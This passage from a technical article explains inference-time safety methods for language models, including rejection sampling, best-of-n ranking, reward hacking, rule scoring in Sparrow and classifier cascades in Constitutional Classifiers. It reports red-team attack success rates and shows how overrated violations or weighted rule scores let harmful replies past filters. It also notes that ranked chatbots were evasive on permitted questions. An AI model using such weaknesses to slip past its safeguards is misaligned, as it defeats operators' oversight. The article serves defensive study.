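With two independent checks, each with a 6% error rate, the residual rate on the hard prompt falls from 55% to about 7%, and the acceptance rate falls from 10% to just under 5%. Independence is hard to achieve. Running the same classifier twice on the same text gives the same score and no benefit, and two classifiers trained on similar data tend to miss the same violations.

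Zhao and colleagues also consider tasks with many steps, where one bad step spoils the result. If the residual rate is 0.064% at every step, an agent that takes 100 steps has a 6% chance of at least one violation. But in their experiments with GPT-6 Astra on long chains of arithmetic, error rates varied sharply from one point in a chain to another, which is a further reason to distrust calculations based on an average.

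Some methods with a mathematical guarantee also limit retries. The chance of releasing a violation in N tries is at most N times the chance in one try. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) builds on this bound to filter replies without a definition of a violation. Its system uses several models, some of which may be unsafe. It picks one at random to write a draft and calculates the draft's probability under every model. It accepts the draft with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these values divided by the average of all of them, where s is the number of models the operator assumes are safe.

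Suppose there are three models and s is two. If all three give a draft the same probability, the system always accepts it. If the model that wrote the draft gives it a probability 100 times higher than each of the other two does, the system accepts it about 3% of the time. After R failed attempts, the system abstains. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models. The method protects against a hidden flaw in one model, but not against prompts that mislead all the models alike. It could also abstain often, because even harmless language models may assign very different probabilities to the same text. Kalai and colleagues tested it on artificial distributions and image generation, so its abstention rate in a chatbot is unknown.

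*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea to keep a chatbot on its subject. A small second model, trained only on text about that subject, also computes the probability of each draft. The system rejects the draft if the chatbot assigns it a far higher probability than the small model does, after adjusting for length. The small model isn't given the prompt, so rewording the prompt can't change the probability it assigns to a given reply. In a medical test with one attempt, the system guaranteed that each off-topic reply in a test set had at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing, whatever the user typed, but it also rejected 15% of proper medical answers.

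Retries recover some of those answers, but the bound grows in proportion to the number of attempts, so ten would weaken it to 1 in 10,000. The bound also applies to each reply separately, and there are a great many possible off-topic replies. Ignoring the prompt causes the same problem as in a rule check. In Emde and colleagues' example, a tax assistant's reply "Once a year" would pass even if the user had asked how often to shower.

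### GUARD: training a better proposal

Redrawing takes a lot of computation when few drafts pass. Kim, Thonet and colleagues show that training alone cannot replace it in general, because an autoregressive model, which writes token by token, cannot always be trained to produce the filtered distribution by itself.

Ordinary fine-tuning fails because it never reduces a token's probability to exactly zero, so any violation the original model could write remains possible, however unlikely. The operator can set a banned word's probability to zero, but this changes the distribution, as with the bank's blocked fund names. Kim, Thonet and colleagues give the example of a ban on the word "malaria". In the ideal distribution, sentences that begin by saying mosquitoes raise the risk of something would be rarer, because many of their natural endings fail the filter. To reproduce this, the model would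 have to compute, at every token, how likely the rest of the reply is to pass.

Their general proof assumes that P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. Suppose a fast generator writes a logic puzzle followed by a proposed answer, and a fast filter checks the answer. The ideal distribution contains only solvable puzzles with correct answers. A fast autoregressive model that matched it would give a puzzle a positive probability only if the puzzle had a solution. Anyone could then use that probability to determine quickly whether a puzzle was solvable, which would contradict the conjecture.

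The theorem shows that such cases exist, but an ordinary safety filter may be much easier than a logic puzzle. Still, the team knew of no way to make a neural autoregressive model match the ideal distribution, even when the filter bans only one word.

Their method, GUARD, divides the work. Training produces a proposal, a version of the generator that comes close to the ideal distribution, and rejection sampling then removes whatever still fails. Let q be the ideal distribution, s the proposal and s′ the distribution of the proposal's accepted drafts. Writing D for the divergence defined above, they prove that

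D(q, s) = D(q, s′) − ln(acceptance rate of s).

The first term on the right measures how much the released replies differ from the ideal, and the second measures how many drafts the filter rejects. Neither term can be negative, so bringing the proposal closer to q lowers the upper limit on both.

They tested this on two tasks that the original models rarely managed. In the first, Gemma 2B had to write a 30-token text containing the string "amazing". Training raised its acceptance rate from about one in 435 drafts to about one in 2.4 (41.6%). In the second, a version of GPT-2 had to give a sad story a happy ending, as judged by a sentiment classifier. Its acceptance rate rose from 0.5% to 30.6%.

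Telling the model about the requirement also raised the acceptance rate, but the outputs were more alike, and "amazing" tended to appear near the start. The best training method began from this instructed model. It drew samples from the current proposal and adjusted the proposal towards the ideal distribution, so more samples became useful as training went on. This took up to 800,000 samples for the first task and 1.5 million for the second, which is worthwhile only if the system will serve many requests.

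Kim, Thonet and colleagues suggest safety as an application but did not test it. GUARD guarantees compliance only with the filter, so every story had an ending that the classifier scored as happy, whether or not a reader would agree. This matters on hard prompts. In the example above, 55% of the drafts that pass the filter are violations, so the ideal distribution is also 55% violations. A proposal that matched it perfectly would release a violation on the first try 55% of the time, compared with 5.7% for the untrained generator. GUARD makes a good filter more efficient, but with a poor one it removes the protection that frequent rejections gave.

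### Avoiding failures that the system has already seen

Plain rejection sampling can make the same mistake again and again, because it learns nothing from a failed draft. Constrained adaptive rejection sampling keeps a record of failures for the current prompt and changes the next draw to avoid them. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, store the record as a tree in which each branch is the beginning of a possible reply. For every beginning u in the tree, the system keeps a weight w(u), the probability that a draft continuing from u avoids all the failures found so far. It then chooses the next token t with probability

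p(t | u) · w(ut) / w(u),

where ut is the beginning u with t added. A token that leads straight to a known failure has a weight of zero. One that often leads to failure later on becomes less likely in proportion, and this is the foresight that token blocking lacks.

In the bank example, the two openings were equally common, but "You could buy" led to a listed fund nine times in ten and "A savings account" one time in ten. Once the tree contains all these failures, the weights are 0.1 after the first opening, 0.9 after the second and 0.5 at the start. The system now writes "You could buy" with probability 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.5, or one time in ten. Discarding finished drafts gave the same share, but the system no longer produces any drafts that it has to discard.

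An older method, adaptive rejection sampling, records only the failure that just occurred. Parys and colleagues also use the checker to find which other tokens would have caused a failure at each position in the draft. Their example is a format that allows only sums of zeros and ones, such as 1+0+1. If the model writes "0++", the older method rules out that beginning. The new one also rules out starting with a plus sign or a 2, and following a 0 with another digit. With the probabilities in their illustration, this removes 63% of the total probability after one draft, compared with 9% for the older method. Successful drafts also help rule out failures, because other tokens would have failed at some of their positions.

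They prove that every accepted output follows the generator's distribution conditioned on passing, and that the acceptance rate never falls as the tree grows. The savings in their tests varied:

| Task with Llama 3.1 8B | Plain redrawing | Older adaptive method | Constrained adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts needed for 100 valid molecules | 793 | 220 | 183 |
| Drafts per database query | 2.06 | 1.39 | 1.11 |

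On the database queries, 57.8% of the new method's outputs returned the right result, compared with 52.5% when the system only blocked invalid tokens. This suggests that distorting the distribution can make answers worse. The method helps most when fewer than about half of the drafts pass and the format allows few tokens at each position. It works poorly when failed drafts have no common beginning. For instance, if the twentieth word of a reply must be a certain word, each failed draft rules out only one of countless ways to reach that position.

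Many safety filters are of this second kind. A classifier that scores finished replies doesn't identify which token made a reply unacceptable, so the tree can record only the complete draft, which the generator was unlikely to repeat word for word anyway. The filters that Kim and colleagues learned from a model's own errors suit the method better, because they can stop a partial draft and so remove a whole branch. The tree is useful mainly when the system draws many outputs from the same prompt, as it might in software testing. The bank's customer wants only one reply, and the next customer's question starts a new tree.

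## Best-of-n: ranking several drafts

Rejection sampling sends the first draft that passes, even if the next one would have been better. Best-of-n draws all n drafts first, then sends the one the reward model scores highest. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the "Pro" tiers of chat services, which devote extra computing to each answer, often use related techniques.

Best-of-n has no threshold and no fallback reply, so it is poorly suited to the hard prompt from the last section, where 95% of drafts are violations. If n = 16, all the drafts will be violations 44% of the time, and best-of-n will then release one even with a perfect reward model. A perfect filter would send the fallback reply instead. With a perfect reward model, generating more drafts reduces how often a violation is released, to 0.6% of the time at n = 100.

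An operator cannot tell from the winning score alone whether the reply is good enough. People usually train reward models on pairs of replies with the better one marked. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, point out that such data can teach a model which reply is better, but not whether either is acceptable. In the standard model of these choices, the chance that people prefer one reply depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding five to every score for a prompt leaves those chances unchanged, so a score of two could belong to a good reply on one prompt and a violation on another.

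### How far the ranking moves the output

Let F(y) be the share of the generator's drafts that score no higher than reply y, and F⁻(y) the share that score strictly lower. The best of n drafts scores no higher than y only if all n do. If no two replies have the same score, this gives

P(release y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

A reply has to appear among the n drafts before the system can release it, so no reply becomes more than n times as likely as it would be with a single draft.

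The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the generator has a simple upper bound:

D ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This follows from replacing each score with its percentile u, between 0 and 1. A single draft is equally likely to fall at any percentile, while the highest of n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) for the highest of n, which equals ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u, and that average is −1/n.

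At n = 16 the bound is about 1.84 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). The divergence for redrawing was −ln a, so best-of-16 moves the output no further than a filter that passes 16% of drafts. At n = 100 the bound is 3.6 nats. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also bounds the divergence in the opposite direction, from the selected replies to the generator's ordinary ones, by n − 1 − ln n. This bound is much larger, 12.2 nats at n = 16, because best-of-n makes low-scoring replies extremely rare.

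Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that ln n − (n − 1)/n, which many papers had treated as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n increases, the formula grows without limit, but the model's actual divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69.

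The formula is accurate when every reply is improbable. If the most likely reply has probability δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is tiny for long answers. The error can be large for stock refusals. Suppose the reply that the reward model scores highest is a refusal that the generator writes word for word 30% of the time. Best-of-16 then returns that refusal 99.7% of the time, and the divergence is about 1.2 nats rather than the 1.84 the formula gives.

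Beirami and colleagues also showed that the winner of n drafts beats one further draft at most n/(n + 1) of the time, as scored by the reward model, because the further draft has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the best of them all. This limit is 80% at n = 4, 94% at n = 16 and 99% at n = 100, so most of the improvement comes from the first few drafts.

### Sixteen drafts against human testers

In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic tested best-of-n with people paid to provoke the chatbot. They compared four chatbots: a plain language model, the same model prompted with many examples of good behaviour, the prompted model with its drafts ranked, and a model trained by reinforcement learning. In the ranked version, a harmlessness model scored 16 drafts and testers saw the best two. Reinforcement learning instead trained the generator to score highly on that harmlessness model.

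Each kind came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The 324 testers did not know which chatbot they were attacking. They made 38,961 attacks across all the models, 3,981 of them on the ranked versions, and rated their own success from 0 to 4.

By these ratings, the ranked chatbots were the hardest to provoke at every size, while the prompt on its own made no discernible difference. The researchers also scored the worst reply in each conversation with the harmlessness model. The reinforcement-learning chatbots' scores improved with size, and at 52 billion parameters they matched those of the ranked version. These scores are weaker evidence than the testers' ratings, because the harmlessness model had also ranked the drafts and guided the reinforcement learning. If it failed to detect a kind of harm, the scores would have missed that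 harm too. The testers' ratings are also imperfect, since reviewers often disagreed about which attacks had succeeded.

The interface may have made best-of-16 look slightly worse than it was, because testers could pick the second-best draft when it was more harmful. But the ranked chatbots tended to be harmless by being evasive. The safest of sixteen drafts is often one that avoids the subject, and a test that counts only harm does not penalize this. Some harmful replies also got through. In one conversation, a ranked chatbot answered a harmful question and began to back away only as the requests grew worse.

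The team tested only n = 16, so the experiment cannot show whether more drafts would have helped. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation once, during training, while best-of-16 has to generate and score sixteen drafts for every reply.

### When more drafts make the reply worse

Every reward model overrates some replies, and a large n gives those replies more chances to appear. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Researchers call the effect overoptimisation or reward hacking. Selection alone produces it, without any intent on the generator's part.

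Suppose 1% of drafts are violations, and the reward model ranks the acceptable drafts perfectly but scores every violation above all of them. The system then releases a violation whenever at least one of the n drafts is a violation, which has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The last column of the table gives the chance that people would prefer the released reply to a single ordinary draft, assuming they rank violations below everything else.

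| Drafts ranked | Violation released | Better than a single draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 4 | 4% | 77% |
| 10 | 10% | 82% |
| 16 | 15% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 37% |

The average reply improves up to about ten drafts, because the ranking usually selects the best acceptable draft. Beyond that, more frequent violations lower the average, and at 100 drafts the user would be better off with no ranking. An operator who chose n to maximize this average would pick nine or ten drafts and raise the violation rate almost tenfold. An operator who cared only about violations would choose n = 1.

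An ordinary accuracy test would barely reveal the problem. Given two random drafts, this reward model picks the better one 98% of the time, because it errs only when exactly one of them is a violation.

Real systems show the same rise and fall. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, answer school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark, and ranked its answers with the OASST reward model. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% by n = 512. On a set of varied reasoning puzzles, accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

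The size of the fall depends heavily on the reward model. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ranked 8,192 answers per GSM8K problem from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. Accuracy was 5.6% lower than with a single answer when they used OASST, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, but 13.1% higher when they used one about five times the size.

Average quality can also rise while bad releases become more common, as in the first rows of the table. In Rho and Lee's experiment, a very small model was supposed to continue film reviews positively. Between n = 1 and n = 32, the mean true score rose, but so did the number of unacceptable replies that the reward model rated as acceptable, from 104 to 210. The experiment used a sentiment classifier instead of human judges, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how common it is in a chatbot.

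Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, average true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. It can improve throughout, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline throughout. The reward model's scores rise in all four cases, so an operator needs another measure of quality to tell them apart.

### When best-of-n is optimal

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every reply correctly is therefore optimal for best-of-n, for any generator and any n. This does not hold in reinforcement learning, where a less accurate reward model can sometimes give better results.

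With an imperfect reward model, the answer depends on how one measures its errors. Huang and colleagues use ε², the mean squared difference between the reward model's score and the true quality over the generator's ordinary drafts. They ask how far the system's average true quality falls below that of some better distribution of replies, π\*.

The comparison needs a measure of how often the generator already writes the kind of reply that π\* favours. If p is the generator's distribution, the coverage coefficient C is the average of π\*(y)/p(y) over replies drawn from π\*. A low value means good coverage. For example, if π\* is the generator restricted to its acceptable drafts, and those make up 5% of the total, C is 20. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss from best-of-n is at most about

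C/n + √(n·ε²).

The C/n term reflects the risk of drawing no good reply and shrinks as n grows. The other term reflects overoptimisation and grows with n. At the best n, for a fixed C, the loss is proportional to ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method achieves a loss proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, these losses are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-n has a loss this large, so a sharper proof could not close the gap.

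The gap disappears under a stricter condition called uniform coverage, which limits π\*(y)/p(y) for every reply, not only on average. Restricting the generator to acceptable drafts meets this condition with the same constant, since the ratio is 20 for every acceptable reply in the example above. So if replies are graded only as acceptable or unacceptable, best-of-n can be close to optimal as long as the operator picks the right n. It does worse when a few improbable replies are worth far more than the rest.

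*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, March 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n. Block is an author on both papers, and the results do not contradict each other because they measure different things.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Average true quality | How often the reply beats one of the generator's own |
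| Reward model's error | Mean squared error of its scores | How often it misorders a pair of ordinary drafts |
| Best-of-n at the best n | Worse than optimal in general | Optimal, up to a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-n at very large n | Can get worse | Can get worse |

Sriraman and Block argue that their measures fit practice better. Reward models learn from comparisons, so nobody observes a numerical "true quality". Multiplying all the scores by ten also changes the squared error but not best-of-n's choices. The two papers' results differ mainly because of rare replies. The earlier paper's bad cases for best-of-n involve a small set of improbable replies with an outsized effect on average quality. A win rate counts each of those replies as one lost comparison, so they hardly matter.

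This is a reason to be careful about applying the favourable result to safety filters. A win rate counts a loss the same whether the reply was dangerous or only dull, which is how the example above could favour ten drafts. Average true quality is a better measure when violations are rare and serious, if the quality scale gives them enough weight.

### Pessimistic and hedged selection

In ordinary best-of-n, raising n both produces more good drafts and selects more strongly for high scores. Several newer methods separate these two effects.

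Sriraman and Block propose drawing N drafts and releasing one at random from the top 1/M of them. With N = 1,600 and M = 16, the system picks one of the 100 highest-scoring drafts. For large N, this is the same as rejection sampling with a threshold set for each prompt so that one draft in sixteen reaches it. No reply becomes more than M times as likely as it was without this selection, however many drafts the system draws.

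In the example where 1% of drafts are overrated violations, all of them rank in the top 6.25%, so the method releases a violation 16% of the time, sixteen times the generator's own rate. The method can't exceed that multiple, whereas the violation rate of ordinary best-of-n approaches 100% as n grows.

Huang and colleagues use a gentler slope in place of a cut-off at the top. Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, gives a reply with score r the weight

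max(0, (r − c)/β),

where the operator sets β and the system calculates c so that the weights average one. If three drafts score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and β is 0.27, then c is 0.3, and the method aims to release them 0%, 25% and 75% of the time. A larger β makes the choice more even. The system applies the weights through the general form of rejection sampling, accepting each draft with a probability proportional to its weight.

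With the right β, InferenceTimePessimism loses as little average true quality as possible, and for any fixed β its guarantee holds however many drafts the system draws. The practical gains were uneven. With OASST on GSM8K, its accuracy was 0.9% above that of a single answer, while ordinary best-of-n was 5.6% below. With the largest reward model, ordinary best-of-n did slightly better, at 13.1% against 12.4%, and many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suspect that this is because the tasks had only right and wrong answers, and under their theory best-of-n should do well on such tasks. Sriraman and Block prove that InferenceTimePessimism can do far worse than their own method on win rate.

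Soft best-of-n draws n drafts and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(r/T), where r is the draft's score. When T is close to zero, it behaves like ordinary best-of-n, and when T is very large, the scores have almost no effect. Khalaf and colleagues add best-of-Poisson, which makes the number of drafts random. Its divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for a given average score.

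Their procedure HedgeTune then looks for the setting that gives the highest true quality. In one test, they made a reward model wrong about only the top 5% of 60,000 replies to a prompt. With about 50 or more drafts, soft best-of-n with the best T gave 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n. When the reward model's scores always conflicted with true quality, the best option was to ignore them and release a random draft.

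HedgeTune needs a sample of replies with true scores, perhaps from a slower and better judge. A sample of a few thousand will probably not include a violation that occurs in one draft in 100,000. But if the reward model overrates that violation, best-of-100 releases it in one reply in 1,000. The number of drafts HedgeTune chooses also depends on what the true scores measure. In the worked example, it would choose nine or ten if the scores measured general preference, and one if the scores measured only violations.

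The right amount of pessimism may also vary from prompt to prompt. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimate it from the spread of the reward model's highest scores. Their theory favours best-of-n when very few drafts score near the maximum, and pessimism when many do. Their method moves between the exponential weights of soft best-of-n and the linear weights of InferenceTimePessimism accordingly, and it outperformed fixed strategies on maths, multiple-choice questions and human preferences across a range of models. However, the spread cannot show whether the highest scores are correct, because an excellent answer and an overrated violation could produce the same pattern.

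Yu and colleagues object that InferenceTimePessimism penalises all unusual replies, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. In their alternative, called caution, they train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on the generator's ordinary replies, which takes no human labels. The network makes larger errors on unusual replies, and the system subtracts a multiple of that error from each draft's score. With caution, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at n = 512, compared with 71.5% without it.

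On the reasoning puzzles, which were unlike anything in the network's training data, caution raised accuracy at n = 512 from 1.7% to 11.0%. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the draft with the smallest error raised it further, to 22.1%. Much of the benefit there evidently came from avoiding strange replies. That would help against violations only when they look strange, and on a prompt where 95% of drafts are violations, the typical draft is a violation.

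Another approach is to rely less on any single reward model. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines several, calibrates how much each one counts, and adjusts the generator's temperature. This reduced reward hacking on maths problems and questions about images while preserving performance. Combining reward models should help most when they make different mistakes, just as two filters with independent errors are better than one.

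None of these methods lets the system decline to answer. Rho and Lee make this possible by changing the training data. Their labellers can reject every reply they are shown, so the reward model learns a zero point. A positive score means that people would rather have the reply than nothing. The system generates drafts in batches and stops once the best so far scores above a threshold. If none does, it can decline to answer.

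The threshold has to rise with the number of drafts, because the best of 32 bad replies will score higher than the best of four. Rho and Lee set it so that, on hard prompts, the best of N drafts is no more likely to clear it than a single draft is to score above zero. In their film-review test, the threshold was 0.26 for four drafts and 0.75 for 32. With two batches of 16, the system accepted 63 unacceptable replies, down from 210, and the share of accepted replies that were acceptable rose from 88.0% to 94.3%. These figures imply that the system accepted over a third fewer replies in total.

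## Combining rules, filters and ranking

Most systems combine rule checks, learned filters and reward models in one of four ways, or in a mixture.

| Design | When it blocks a draft | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto before ranking | Any check fails it | Every released draft passed every check | The checks' false alarms add up |
| Rules as terms in a score | Another draft has a higher total | None for any single rule | A model has to score every draft on every rule |
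| Simple cascade | A cheap check flags it and a costlier one agrees | No more false alarms than the costlier check would raise alone | The costlier check never sees what the cheap one misses |
| Final check on the chosen text | The chosen text fails it | The text that reaches the user passed the check | A failure wastes the drafting and ranking |

### The same two checks, connected differently

Suppose 10% of the bank's drafts are violations, or 100 out of 1,000. A rule check catches 40% of the violations (its recall) and blocks 1% of the acceptable drafts. A learned filter catches 90% of the violations and blocks 5% of the acceptable drafts.

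| Arrangement | Violations let through | Acceptable drafts blocked | Residual violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 60 | 9 | 6.3% |
| Filter alone | 10 | 45 | 1.16% |
| Either can block, independent errors | 6 | 54 | 0.70% |
| Either can block, but the rule catches only what the filter catches | 10 | 54 | 1.17% |
| Both must flag the draft, independent errors | 64 | fewer than 1 | 6.6% |

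When either check can block a draft, the rule helps only with the 10 violations that the filter misses. If the two checks' errors are independent, the rule catches four of those 10 (40%) and leaves six. If it catches none of them, the residual rate is slightly higher than with the filter alone, because the rule has removed about nine acceptable drafts and no additional violations.

The rule's overall recall of 40% is therefore a poor guide to its value here. To estimate that value, the bank would have people label drafts that passed the filter, then measure the share of violations among them that the rule catches. Adding the rule lowers the residual rate if that share is higher than the share of acceptable drafts it blocks, here 1%. A list of fund names might not meet this condition, since a filter trained on investment advice probably catches most sentences that recommend a named fund. The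 pattern for account numbers is more likely to meet it, because such a filter may not flag an eight-digit number.

The bank should also compare adding the rule with lowering the filter's threshold. Together, the two checks block 5.95% of acceptable drafts. If the filter alone could catch 94% of violations at that false-alarm rate, it would do as well as the pair.

Errors can also overlap less than chance would predict. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) describes an invoice-paying agent from a hackathon, tested on 500 synthetic invoices, 300 of which it should not have paid. The agent paid 178 of the 300 when it used only a language model, and 89 when it used only coded checks. When either could stop a payment, it paid none, although independent errors would have let through about 53. In a blind test, run before the team added some of its checks, the agent paid 337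 of 600 bad invoices with the model alone, 174 with the code alone, and 29 with both. It would have paid about 98 with both if the errors had been independent.

A likely reason is that code can compare amounts and account numbers, while a model can detect that a message is pressuring the clerk. The combination also held up seven of the 200 legitimate invoices, while the model alone held up two. Handschuh and colleagues took these figures from the team's published result files and did not rerun the tests.

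### A veto before ranking

With a veto, the system first drops every draft that fails a check and then ranks the rest. Google's chatbot LaMDA worked this way in 2022, as Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, explain. It discarded drafts whose predicted safety fell below a threshold and ranked the others by

3 · P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting),

where each P is the predicted probability that a person would give the draft that label. A witty draft could make up for being vague, but no amount of wit could make up for a low safety score. The veto was a learned filter, trained on crowdworkers' labels, so the guarantee covered the filter's verdict and not safety itself. The checks added little computation, because LaMDA scored its own drafts. Having just written a draft, it needed to process only a few more tokens to rate it.

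A veto lets best-of-n decline to answer when no draft passes, a fallback it otherwise lacks. The veto cannot correct the ranking of the drafts that pass. In the bank example with independent errors, six drafts in 1,000 are violations that both checks miss. A set of 16 drafts has a 9% chance of containing at least one, and a reward model that overrates such drafts would pick it, which is overoptimisation on a smaller scale.

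False alarms limit how many rules can have a veto. If each of 23 rules wrongly blocks 1% of acceptable drafts, and these mistakes are independent, together the rules block 21% of acceptable drafts. To keep the total at 5%, each rule could wrongly block only about 0.2%. Drawing another sample makes up for some of these mistakes, but a norm that people find hard to judge is a poor candidate for a veto.

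### Rules as terms in a score

DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow used rules differently. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, wrote 23 natural-language rules for it. One forbade financial advice but allowed answers to general questions about investment, much like the bank's rule. A trained model read the conversation with each rule and estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken it.

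For each reply, Sparrow wrote eight drafts, four from its own knowledge and four using the results of two web searches. It released the draft with the highest value of

e^R / (e^R + e^A) · (r₁ · r₂ · … · rₙ)^(1/n).

Here R is the draft's score from a reward model, A is the average score on a validation set, and rᵢ is the estimated probability that the draft follows rule i. The first factor is 0.5 for a draft of average quality and approaches 1 for a very good one. The second factor is the geometric mean of the rᵢ.

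The geometric mean keeps small doubts about many rules from combining into a low score. A draft that scores 0.95 on all 23 rules has a geometric mean of 0.95, while the plain product would be 0.31. But the geometric mean also reduces the effect of a single serious violation. If a draft scores 0.01 on one rule and 1 on the other 22, its geometric mean is 0.01^(1/23), or 0.82, so near-certainty that the draft breaks a rule lowers its score by only 18%.

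Suppose this draft's preference score is one point higher than that of an average-quality draft that follows every rule. The reward model then predicts that people would choose the rule-breaking draft 73% of the time. That draft scores 0.73 × 0.82 = 0.60 and the other scores 0.50, so Sparrow would output the rule-breaking draft. Rejecting any draft with a rule score below 0.5 would prevent this.

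The outcome depends on how good the clean draft is. If it is one point above average and the other draft is two points above, the clean one wins by 0.73 to 0.72. But if the clean draft is only average, a very popular draft loses to it only if one of the popular draft's rule scores is extremely low. The popular draft's first factor can be close to 1, about twice the average draft's, so its geometric mean would have to fall below about 0.5 for it to lose. With 22 perfect scores, the remaining rule score would have to be below about one in eight million.

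An operator who adds rules to make the system safer would make this worse, because each new rule weakens every existing one. The same score of 0.01 multiplies the total by 0.40 with five rules, 0.82 with 23 and 0.95 with 100.

In one experiment, Glaese and colleagues used the rule scores more like a veto, taking the highest violation probability across all the rules to predict whether a conversation broke any of them. This ranked a random violating conversation above a random compliant one 85% of the time, against 77% for a classifier trained on the same conversations with a single label for any violation. Separate rules were evidently easier to learn, but at 85%, a veto strict enough to catch most violations would probably also block many acceptable replies, which is a reason to prefer a softer penalty. These classifiers learned from fewer than 400 conversations, so a rule model with more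 data might do better.

Paid testers then tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, and succeeded in 8% of conversations. This version had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so the scoring formula explains only part of the result. The effect of ranking is easier to see in factual answers. For a version trained only on good examples, people found 57% of answers with evidence plausible and supported. Ranking eight drafts raised this to 76%. The best version, which also used reinforcement learning, reached 78%.

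Sparrow did not get better at following the rules against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical or legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest several causes. Web searches often turned up convincing support for answers that broke the rules. The team had also collected less data on some rules to protect the raters' well-being. And many of the people who chose between replies had never worked on the rules, so they may have preferred replies that broke them. If so, a high preference score would have counteracted the rule score, which has little weight in the geometric mean.

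### Cheap checks before costly ones

A veto runs every check on every draft that is still in the running. A cascade saves money by running the costly check only on the cases that a cheap one flags. If the cheap check costs c₁, the costly one c₂, and a share e of cases goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

c₁ + e · c₂.

In the last row of the table for the bank's two checks, the rule runs first and flags only 40 of the 100 violations. The other 60 never reach the filter, so improving the filter would not help catch them. A word list is useful as an extra veto, but it would work poorly as the first stage of a cascade.

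A good first stage catches nearly all violations, even if it raises many false alarms, because the second stage can clear those. Suppose the first stage catches 98% of violations and flags 10% of acceptable drafts, and the bank's learned filter is the second stage. The filter then has to read only 188 of the 1,000 drafts. If the two stages' errors are independent, the cascade lets through about 12 violations, compared with 10 for the filter alone, but it blocks only four or five acceptable drafts instead of 45.

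Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers moved from the first design to the second. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) put one classifier on the user's messages and another on the model's replies, and either could block the exchange. They trained both on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted content. In the first version, the constitution concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

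In a sample of prompts from people hired to attack the system, 14% succeeded against the model's own safety training alone. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The second classifier therefore stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that got past the first. Whether the bank's rule was worth adding depended on the same kind of fraction.

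That prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial service. Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers using a constitution on chemical weapons and more examples of permitted content. On a separate set of automated attacks, the classifiers reduced the attacks' success rate from 86% to less than 5%. They raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

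The successor by Cunningham and colleagues started by replacing the pair with one "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the conversation before it. An output classifier that sees only the reply, like a rule check, can't tell whether "Yes, I would" is investment advice. The exchange classifier was more robust, but it used 50% more compute than the pair because a larger model now read the replies.

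The team then put a classifier that used about a third as much compute in front of an updated exchange classifier. The first classifier read all traffic and sent roughly 10% of it to the second, so it accounted for about 77% of the cascade's compute. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but the updated exchange classifier alone would have used three times less, so the routing contributed less than a factor of two.

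To reduce the computation needed for the first stage, they used a linear probe. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score. The protected model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. The team estimated that, for one open model, a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier takes about 8 billion.

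In the final system, the probe watches every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier. The classifier does not get the last word. The system combines the two scores as

0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score

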